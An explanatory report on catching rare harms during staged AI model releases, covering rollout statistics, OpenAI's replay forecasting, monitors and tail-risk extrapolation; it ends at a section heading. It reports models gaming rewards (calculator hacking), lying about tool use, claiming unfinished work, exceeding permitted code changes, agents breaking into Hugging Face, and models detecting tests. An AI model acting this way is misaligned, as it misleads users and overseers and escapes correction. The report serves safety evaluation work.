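# Detecting Rare Harms During the Staged Release of AI Model Updates

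## How model updates are released in stages, and what makes a harm rare

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a new version of an AI model to a growing share of users or traffic instead of to everyone at once. Software companies have long released ordinary code this way. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have adopted the practice because it limits the damage from a bad version, which reaches few people and can be replaced with the old one. But some harmful behaviour occurs only once in thousands or millions of replies, so a release small enough to be safe may end before the behaviour occurs at all.

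A model update is any change to a deployed model that can alter its behaviour. It can be new weights (the numbers a model learns in training), a new system prompt (the instructions a developer places before every conversation), or new serving software (the code that runs the model and passes requests to it). In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its programming tool Claude Code that involved no new weights, and each made the product worse for some users. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers made the model reason less by default before replying, changed how the tool handles earlier reasoning after a session sits idle, and added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies.

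Updates come quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about the first year of GPT-4o, which then served ChatGPT. Businesses that build on these models also switch quickly. Cawley's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports data from Vercel, a web hosting company, showing that a model's half-life was six weeks and that most AI traffic went to models less than two months old. Those figures come from one vendor and may not hold for chatbot users, but they suggest that a slow harm may have little time to appear before the next version arrives.

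An update also seldom fails outright. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk on Microsoft's Azure Copilot assistant, Burns (2025) observed that a new model or prompt makes some responses better and others worse, so engineers can rarely classify it as simply working or broken and have to measure across many inputs. For harms, the quantity to measure is prevalence, the share of turns (single model replies), conversations or users in which a behaviour occurs. Prevalence can vary greatly depending on which of these is counted. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing fault in August 2025 sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Rare harms accumulate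 over users in the same way. If a failure occurs at random once in 100,000 turns, a person who receives ten replies a day has roughly a 3.6% chance of encountering it within a year.

### From offline tests to full release

Developers order the stages differently and often skip some. A full sequence begins with offline tests, in which the model answers a fixed set of prompts on the developer's own machines and no user sees the replies. A test set usually holds between a few hundred and tens of thousands of prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that testers pick many of these prompts because they are hard or dangerous, so the failure rate on such a set is a poor estimate of how often the model fails with real users. Experts at the company also talk with the model directly, and red-teamers deliberately try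 to make it misbehave.

Next, the developer replays past traffic by removing the old model's reply from recorded conversations and having the new model write another. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. Again, no user receives the output, but the scale is larger. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and, in a side experiment, replayed 100,000 public conversations through each of three models.

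Employees then use the new version in their own work, which can produce a lot of data for coding tools. The same researchers drew roughly 120,000 staff sessions from only part of the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a typical agent session can involve hundreds of actions. But staff are unusual users, and they may not have the same product as the public. When Anthropic investigated the complaints about Claude Code, it found that an internal experiment had made the idle-session fault harder to reproduce, and that an unrelated display change had suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Anthropic had also tested the instruction to keep replies short internally for several weeks without finding a problem. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

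Some developers also invite customers to volunteer to try an early version. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates. Volunteers are good at spotting odd behaviour because they bring real tasks and are willing to complain, but there are few of them. Five thousand volunteers who each receive ten replies a day would generate 700,000 turns in two weeks.

After that, the update reaches people who did not ask for it, usually through a small A/B test, in which the developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the two groups over the same period. OpenAI says its tests cover "a small number of our users" but gives no figure. Anthropic likewise sends changes first to small "canary" groups of unstated size. If a service has ten million daily users who each receive ten replies, a test on 1% of those users covers a million of the service's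 100 million daily turns.

If nothing alarming turns up, the developer raises the share in steps, perhaps to 10% and then to half. The rules for these increases vary by company, and the process can be quick. OpenAI began rolling out its April 2025 GPT-4o update on a Thursday and finished the next day. It soon withdrew the update because the model flattered users.

At full release, everyone normally moves to the new version, which then handles the imagined service's 100 million turns a day. The developer can still keep a holdout group of randomly chosen users on the old version. Without one, the developer has no group to compare against, and a change in how users fare after the release could just as easily come from the season, the news or a redesign of the app.

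### Random shares and selected customers

An A/B test is a fair comparison because it assigns users to the old or new version at random. Both groups then contain about the same proportions of teenagers, programmers, people in distress and would-be criminals, so if outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the update is the likely cause. The same reasoning applies to a percentage rollout as long as the developer keeps choosing users at random. It does not apply to tests with staff or volunteers, or to a rollout whose first 10% are, say, the residents of one country or the highest-paying subscribers.

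In September 2026, OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations it had selected for a programme called Daybreak Access. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Advanced cybersecurity work was initially reserved for a smaller group of testers, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that these testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government. OpenAI planned to watch how the model performed for them before extending access. A preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 was even more limited, going to 20 partners whose names the US government had approved, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model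 Under Pressure From US*.

Releasing a model first to defenders, such as people who protect power grids, is a sensible way to keep a dangerous tool from attackers while defenders fix their systems, but it is a bad way to estimate how common a harm will be among the public. These defenders send far more requests about software exploits than the public does, and few of them will confide in the model. If they set off a misuse alarm ten times as often as ordinary users of the previous model, the difference may come entirely from who the users are. If they report no cases of emotional dependence in a month, that is weak evidence that lonely teenagers won't become dependent.

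The phrase "staged release" once referred to publishing a model in increasingly large versions, as OpenAI did in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a version with 124 million parameters (another word for weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, lists fake news, impersonation and automated abuse as the reasons for holding back the larger versions. Anyone could download the small versions while OpenAI studied the risks of the large ones, both in-house and with external partners (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023). OpenAI did not select users at random, and it could not take the weights back once people had copies, whereas it can withdraw a model that runs only on servers it controls.

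*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) acknowledged that staged release may not reveal every use of a model, and proposed that a neutral third party decide who gets early access. The third party might choose a wider range of testers, who would have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering finding. But the testers would still be chosen, and estimating how often something happens to users in general requires a random sample of those users.

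### Why a failure is rare

A harm may occur only once in ten million turns for different reasons, and to find it, a developer has to know which one applies.

A harm may be rare because the prompt that triggers it is unusual. The idle-session fault in Claude Code affected only sessions left inactive for more than an hour, but in those sessions it recurred on every later turn, so failure was close to certain once the conditions were met. A tester can run ordinary cases for months without seeing such a fault, yet find it on the first try after thinking to test those conditions.

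A harm can also be rare because an ordinary prompt only occasionally produces a bad output. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and picks one partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer a thousand times and a terrible one once. A crude example occurred in August 2025, when a misconfiguration on Anthropic's servers occasionally gave high probability to pieces of text that should almost never appear, and some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic says another bug from the same weeks could let a prompt work perfectly on one request and fail on the next. Clever prompts do little to reveal failures like these, so testers have to repeat ordinary prompts a very large number of times.

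Harm can also be rare because few users are vulnerable to it or seek it out. A reply that urges someone to trust their instincts over a doctor's advice will not affect most readers but may be dangerous to a person in a manic episode. Malicious users are also rare, but the rate of harm they cause is much less stable because they search for prompts that work, then reuse and share them. A low count in the first week of a test can therefore badly understate later harm.

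These factors multiply. Suppose one turn in 1,000 comes from a person in a vulnerable state, one in 100 of those turns touches the dangerous subject, and the model gives the harmful reply in one of 100 such cases. The harm then occurs once in 1,000 × 100 × 100, or ten million, turns. That rate looks negligible averaged over all traffic, but a vulnerable person who raises the subject has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the harmful reply each time the model responds.

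### Whom the harm reaches

However often a harm occurs, a developer can detect it only if it leaves a trace in something the developer records. The easiest harms to detect are visible in a single reply, such as instructions for a crime or a fabricated fact. A grader, an automated classifier that is usually another language model, can label these replies turn by turn. For GPT-5.4 in live use, Williams and colleagues report about 110 turns per 100,000 with disallowed sexual content and about 4 per 100,000 with disallowed content on self-harm. OpenAI produced these figures with its own graders, using a filtered subset of ChatGPT traffic that excludes business customers and conversations with attached files.

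Other harms build up in one user over weeks. Someone may come to depend on a chatbot for company, or grow more suspicious as it keeps agreeing with them, without ever receiving a reply that a grader would flag. A five-day test can end before these harms are measurable, even if the update is harming a fair number of people.

Some harms affect people who never used the model. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was not in either group of any A/B test and could not report the harm through a thumbs-down button. The harm also occurred before the release stages had properly begun, because the agents were still in testing. For Astra, OpenAI accordingly treats unauthorised actions by the model itself as a separate danger from malicious users, both during internal development and after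 release.

A few harms are visible only across a population. If a model leans slightly towards one side in millions of replies about an election, or suggests the same flawed code to thousands of programmers, each reply may look acceptable and do no noticeable harm to the user who receives it. The effect is on the vote or on the world's software, so it reaches users of the old version as much as users of the new one.

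### The rule of three

If a developer checks *n* turns and finds no instance of some failure, the failure may still exist, but a standard statistical calculation limits how common it could be. If the true rate is *p* and the turns are independent, the chance of seeing no instance in *n* turns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a value very close to 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any rate higher than 3/*n* would have produced at least one instance more than 95% of the time.

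Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody has seen in a trial. It has been in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The approximation is loose for small samples, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact limit.

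The same rule also gives the number of turns needed to observe a failure of a given rate. If a failure occurs once in 10 million turns, a developer needs about 30 million turns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The chance is 63% with 10 million turns and less than 10% with one million, which is a large replay.

The table below applies the rule to each stage. The live-stage volumes are based on the imagined service with 100 million turns a day, and the earlier-stage volumes are rough sizes consistent with the figures above.

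| Stage | Who meets the new version | Volume | Highest rate compatible with no instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | No users | 10,000 prompts | 1 in 3,300, on the test prompts |
| Replay | No users | 1 million turns | 1 in 330,000, on past traffic |
| Staff use | Employees | 120,000 sessions | 1 in 40,000 sessions, among staff |
| Opt-in testers | 5,000 volunteers | 700,000 turns | 1 in 230,000, among volunteers |
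| A/B test on 1% for a week | 100,000 random users | 7 million turns | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Rollout at 10% for three days | 1 million random users | 30 million turns | 1 in 10 million |
| Full release for 30 days | All 10 million users | 3 billion turns | 1 in 1 billion |

The imagined service would need a month to collect 30 million turns at 1% of traffic, three days at 10%, and about seven hours at full release. By full release, the failure that occurs once in 10 million turns would be happening about ten times a day.

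These limits are optimistic in several ways. The rule assumes that sampled turns resemble future turns, but those from staff sessions and hand-picked prompts do not. The limit must also be calculated separately for each group of people. If one turn in 1,000 comes from a vulnerable user, 30 million clean turns include only 30,000 from such users, so the limit for them is 1 in 10,000. For a harm that builds up over weeks, each person counts as one independent trial, so the A/B test in the table has an *n* of 100,000, however many replies those people receive.

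Someone also has to notice the failure when it occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking any claim of "no events" by asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Williams and colleagues took the risk of missed cases into account when they checked live GPT-5.4 traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. They sampled about 700,000 items, for which the rule of three would give a limit of roughly 0.4 per 100,000. But they assumed that their audit would reliably catch a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. Under these assumptions, the lowest rate they could claim to detect was 2.9 per 100,000, nearly seven times higher.

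## Replaying past conversations through the new model

The deployment simulation study by Williams and colleagues is the most detailed test of replay so far. It uses a slightly refined version of the list of misaligned behaviours from an earlier post on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* (December 2025), by Williams, Raymond and Carroll. OpenAI staff wrote both, and outsiders cannot repeat the main experiment because they lack access to the conversations.

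### From an old conversation to a forecast

The procedure starts with recent conversations between users and the currently deployed model. Software removes account identifiers and personal details. The researchers then pick user messages uniformly at random and cut off each conversation after the chosen message. They call the remaining part a prefix. The candidate model, which is awaiting release, writes the next reply in an environment built to resemble the live product.

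Suppose a user asked the old model four questions about a medicine, and the sampler picks the third. The candidate receives the first two questions, the old model's answers to them, and the third question. It writes one reply, and the replay ends. The fourth question is left out because the user may have asked it in response to something only the old model wrote.

An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the team's list, and the team adds any it cares about. For each behaviour on the list, the team freezes the wording of a grader's instructions. The share of replies that the grader labels as showing the behaviour is the forecast of its rate once the new model is in service. In the study's notation, *X* → *Y* means replies by model *X* to prefixes from model *Y*, so *r*<sub>c</sub>(*X* → *Y*) is the forecast of *r*<sub>c</sub>(*X*) for behaviour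 *c*.

If the company releases the model, the team runs the same graders on live conversations with it. The team can then check whether each rate rose or fell as forecast, how close the forecast was, and whether the audit missed an important behaviour. Most safety tests can't be checked this way, because a result such as a 95% pass rate on a set of hard prompts doesn't predict how the model will behave in ordinary traffic.

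### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues applied the method to the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the others. The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception or shirking, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

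The team compared replay with two forecasting methods that require fewer resources. One used OpenAI's existing set of hard prompts, which were taken from past conversations where earlier models had failed and cover nine of the disallowed-content categories. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the previous one.

Replay did well at forecasting the direction of large changes. Across three model replacements, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did in seven. Replay's advantage is real but slightly overstated, because three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any prompt and the test therefore gave no direction. Only four of the 13 changes came from GPT-5.4, the one release for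 which the team made its forecasts before seeing the outcomes. In the 14 cases where the rate changed by less, replay was right eight times and the hard prompts nine.

Replay also estimates rates directly, whereas hard prompts can give a rate only through a formula fitted to earlier releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 turns, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were much larger, as this selection from the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts shows.

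| Behaviour (per 100,000 turns) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools well. It also predicted that calculator hacking, a deceptive use of the web browser described below, would almost disappear, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Replay predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, but the observed rate was two and a half times the old one.

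Across all 20 behaviours, replay did not forecast better than assuming that nothing would change. The team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If the grader labels *K* of *N* live replies, a forecast *p* scores −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*, and lower is better. Replay scored better on 11 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was about 0.66, so chance alone would favour replay at least this much roughly two times in three. Common behaviours affect the average most, so replay's bad forecast for fabricated facts cancelled out its good one for lying about tools. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

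Assuming that a behaviour's rate will stay the same is hard to beat when the rate changes little. On nine of the 20 behaviours, the rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were less than 1.5 times apart, and replay came closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than the old rate did on only three of those. It came closer on eight of the 11 behaviours that changed more. OpenAI's announcement emphasises the larger changes because developers most need to get those right, and does not mention the overall result. That priority is reasonable, but nobody can tell which behaviours have changed more until the model is in use, and a developer has to decide how to interpret all 20 forecasts before release.

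How far to trust the forecasts also depends on their history. The team publicly registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then found two mistakes in the comparison figures. One made the hard prompts seem worse than they were. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse too.

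Correcting both weakened the case for replay. Against the hard prompts, the p-value rose from 0.006 with the April forecasts to 0.047 after the corrections, with replay ahead in six of nine categories. That is still below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the researchers write that the result should not count as confirmatory because they changed the analysis after seeing the results. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, did not beat either rival at that threshold (p about 0.13 against the hard prompts and 0.64 against the old rates).

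### Where the errors came from

A replay can be inaccurate because the simulated environment differs from the live product, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and conversations matched the live ones, so any gap between the replayed rate and the observed rate must come from the environment. They then compared this replay with the original one, in which GPT-5.4 had answered prefixes from GPT-5.2. These two replays used the same model and environment and differed only in the conversations.

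The environment caused most of the worst errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the environment errors arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, an engineering problem they say they have since fixed. The two kinds of error can also offset each other, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the simulation was accurate.

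If this diagnosis is right, the method should improve a good deal, since a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask, but forecasts have yet to show that improvement. OpenAI used replay before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the pipeline as "still experimental" and its biases as sometimes significant. OpenAI found the biases by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations through GPT-5.4 itself and getting rates that differed from the live ones. Any developer can run this check on the outgoing model to learn which forecasts to distrust before releasing the new one.

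Rates also vary from week to week while the same model is deployed. The team sampled GPT-5.2's conversations over about seven weeks, and now thinks that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

### Searching for behaviour nobody has named

A grader can count only behaviours that someone has specified, so the audit for unknown behaviour matters most for finding unexpected ones. Its one success so far is finding calculator hacking. The model uses its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic and behaves as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

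The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could not have found it by rereading GPT-5's replies. Williams and colleagues later simulated the GPT-5.1 release using GPT-5's conversations, and their audit found it. They call this limited evidence because it concerns only one, fairly common behaviour. In GPT-5.1, the behaviour's rate was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's forecasts.

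The audit of live GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. Its detection limit depends on the requirement of ten appearances and the allowance for ten new behaviours. To keep the chance of missing any of the ten below 5%, the team allowed each one a chance of 0.05/10, or 0.5%. The threshold is then the rate *θ* at which

P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000 turns) = 0.005.

For rare events, this probability depends almost entirely on the expected number of occurrences, 700,000 × *θ*. It falls to 0.005 when that number is 20, which corresponds to a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 turns, or one in 35,000. The threshold is this high mainly because a behaviour must appear ten times. If the team had allowed for only one new behaviour, the threshold would still have been about 2.2 per 100,000.

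The same calculation gives a much weaker guarantee before release, when there is less to read. With 200,000 replayed replies, roughly the number of conversations the team had from GPT-5.2, the threshold rises to 10 per 100,000. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, but that limit applies to behaviour for which a grader already exists. Even with a grader, a replay of 200,000 messages would contain on average one instance of behaviour that rare, and none 37% of the time.

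These estimates assume that the audit catches every pattern that appears at least ten times. If a pattern had to appear 50 times to be noticed, the threshold for 700,000 turns would be about 10 per 100,000 instead of 2.86. A related test suggests that the assumption is optimistic. OpenAI has a monitor that rates misbehaviour in its staff's coding sessions from 0 to 4. Engineers removed the description of one known category at a time from the monitor's instructions and checked how it then rated sessions of that kind. Of the sessions it had originally rated 3, it still rated 95% at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers mainly read sessions rated 3 or 4, so the monitor could easily flag an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour without anyone reading the session. OpenAI says it is building further stages to pick out unusual cases at the lower levels.

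Another way to find unexpected changes is to compare two versions without deciding in advance what counts as bad. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) give the same prompts to both versions and group the prompts by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and describes how the versions differ. A second language model then gets that description and fresh replies from the same group, without being told which version wrote them, and scores each reply by which version it seems to match. The researchers keep a description only if these scores separate the two versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

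To check the method, researchers gave one copy of a Gemini model hidden instructions to adopt a particular persona and left the other copy alone. They did this four times for each of 36 personas. In every run, at least one group of prompts unrelated to the persona produced a description that matched the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did.

The researchers then tried the method on modified models whose side effects nobody had planted. One was a Llama model edited to change ten facts, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model kept bringing up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. It also became more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional test that scored only "yes" or "no" answers had shown almost no change. In another model, trained to forget Harry Potter, the researchers found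 no differences on prompts about personality and values. On prompts about named people and things, its answers were vaguer, less complete and less accurate, though the effect was mild.

This method is cheap, at about nine cents per description, and a developer could run it on replayed conversations, which already supply pairs of replies to the same message. It suits changes that affect many replies, but Pope and colleagues warn that it may miss rare failures. A behaviour that occurs in one reply in 1,000 has about a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of 20. If the edited model had praised dictators only once in 10,000 replies, the method would almost certainly have missed it.

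### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Replay also helps because models can often recognise written tests, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, comparing live conversations, replayed ones and a range of conventional tests.

A separate copy of GPT-5.2 first classified each transcript as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of the live conversations as tests, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each type of conventional test. The conventional tests were mostly recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the live conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

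Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, so the team also searched the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before it replies. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that someone was testing its alignment in 0.018% of live conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of samples from tests designed to provoke scheming. That last average depends heavily on a test of whether the model would sabotage safety evaluations, which had about 6,000 samples and a rate of 43.7%. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the model produced no such reasoning. A broader measure, which counted any reasoning about oversight or grading, gave 0.12% for live conversations, 0.076% for replayed ones and 62% for the scheming tests.

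Replayed conversations seem to give the model few clues that it is being tested, probably because real people wrote the user messages. But the model in this experiment replayed its own past conversations, so the earlier replies in each prefix were in its own style. A candidate model normally has to continue from its predecessor's replies, and might notice the difference in style. Also, the chain-of-thought measures can detect only suspicion that the model writes down.

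### Replaying the work of agents

Agent sessions are harder to replay than text-only chats. An agent edits files, runs programs and sends network requests, and each action depends on the results of the last. A developer can rarely rebuild the exact state of every system that a past session touched. Connecting an unreleased model to the real systems would be worse, since it might leak data or delete files during the test.

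OpenAI uses another language model as a tool simulator. When the candidate issues a command, the simulator writes what the command would probably have returned. To make these results realistic, Williams and colleagues gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands with their results, and read-only access to network services. The simulator can also run commands on the copied code if those commands need no outside resources.

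They tested the result by showing GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asking it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it used all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. However, GPT-5.4 had also written the simulated results, and another model or a person might spot signs that it misses.

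OpenAI used this version to study GPT-5.5 before its staff widely adopted the model. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all of the misalignment was minor. It more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question. Both models reached the second-highest level of severity in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached the highest. In September 2026, OpenAI reported simulating GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, Astra set off about half as many high-severity warnings as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not yet published a comparison of such forecasts with what agents later did for outside customers.

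### Replay with public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot use its logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 if they agreed to have their chats published. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, they correctly predicted which would misbehave less, whereas guessing would be right 50% of the time.

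That is a good result for conversations two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, reports uneven accuracy. About 95% of its forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate, and WildChat prompts elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 about as often as live use had. But for the six behaviours most tied to agents and tools, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains little work with agents or tools, and two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

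Outsiders also cannot usually read a model's chain of thought, which helps a grader tell an honest mistake from a deception. Without the chain of thought, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Sheahan and Carroll then replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and ranked the models. Eleven of them were also ranked using Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for probing models with invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed closely. The judge was an OpenAI model, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have been biased towards other OpenAI models.

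An outside auditor can therefore use public replay to flag a chatbot that misbehaves ten times as often as its predecessor, but the method is too imprecise to confirm a developer's claim that the rate of some misbehavior has fallen by a third.

### What a single reply leaves out

Replay stops after one reply, so it cannot show what the user would have done next. If a new model is warmer than the old one, people may confide in it more, stay longer and return more often. Replay would miss these changes because each replayed prefix comes from a conversation that the old model helped to steer, with a user who was used to that model. Williams and colleagues say that simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments, but this requires simulating the user too, and a simulated user may not grow attached to a chatbot as a lonely person does.

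In the error analysis, replacing GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's own from the second and third weeks after release changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. The newer conversations reflected any adaptation by then, which suggests that for a modest update, adaptation in the first few weeks may be a smaller problem than faulty simulation. The finding does not cover habits that take months to form.

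New uses are even harder to test this way, because people who have learned that the old model cannot do a task stop asking for it. The logs therefore contain few of the requests that a more capable model will attract. The same problem arises when an update adds a tool or a connection to other software. The four models in the study were closely related, and the researchers caution against applying their results to a release that greatly expands what a model can do. Replaying ten times as many old conversations would help find rarer failures in familiar requests, but it would reveal almost nothing about requests that people have not yet thought to make.

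## Forecasting failures too rare for a small test to contain

By the rule of three, a replay of 200,000 conversations with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 67,000. But counting failures discards much of the information in a test. When a model refuses a dangerous request, it may have been almost certain to refuse, or it may have had a 5% chance of complying. A count treats both refusals the same, although the second request would take about 20 attempts on average to succeed.

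### Elicitation probability

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the elicitation probability. For a query *x* and a behaviour *B*, *p*(*x*) is the probability that a randomly sampled reply to *x* shows *B*. A developer can estimate it by sending *x* many times and counting how often the replies show *B*. If the behaviour is one fixed sentence, the developer can calculate *p*(*x*) without sampling by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of the sentence.

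Many queries have a small but nonzero elicitation probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. When each model wrote only its single most likely reply, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it wrote 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply. The rate rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the best performer.

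### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use these probabilities to forecast how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. They measure *p*(*x*) for a few hundred or a thousand test queries and convert each value into a score:

ψ(*x*) = −ln(−ln *p*(*x*))

A higher score still means a riskier query. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, among the highest scores,

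ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

which is a straight line. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. A deployment of *n* queries should contain about one query from the riskiest 1/*n*, so they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score, then undo the conversion to get the worst query's elicitation probability:

*Q*<sub>ψ</sub>(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

*Q*<sub>p</sub>(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*Q*<sub>ψ</sub>(*n*)))

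The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three standard distributions. One of these, the Gumbel, has a tail that is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues support the choice of Gumbel with an analogy to how a model's errors shrink with more training, so the case for it depends mainly on whether the forecasts are accurate.

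Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the worst has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the tenth worst has 1 in a million, and the eight ranked between them fall on the line joining the two. Then *a* is about −5.68 and *b* about −19.5. For 100,000 queries, *Q*<sub>ψ</sub> is −1.41 and *Q*<sub>p</sub> is 0.017, so the worst query is forecast to succeed about once in 60 attempts, even though no test query had a probability above 1 in 10,000. The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the test results. If the worst test query had a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the line were refitted with the tenth worst unchanged, the forecast would drop to about 1 in 3,000.

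The same line also forecasts the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. It can forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* queries once, which is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)). This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

### How large the errors were

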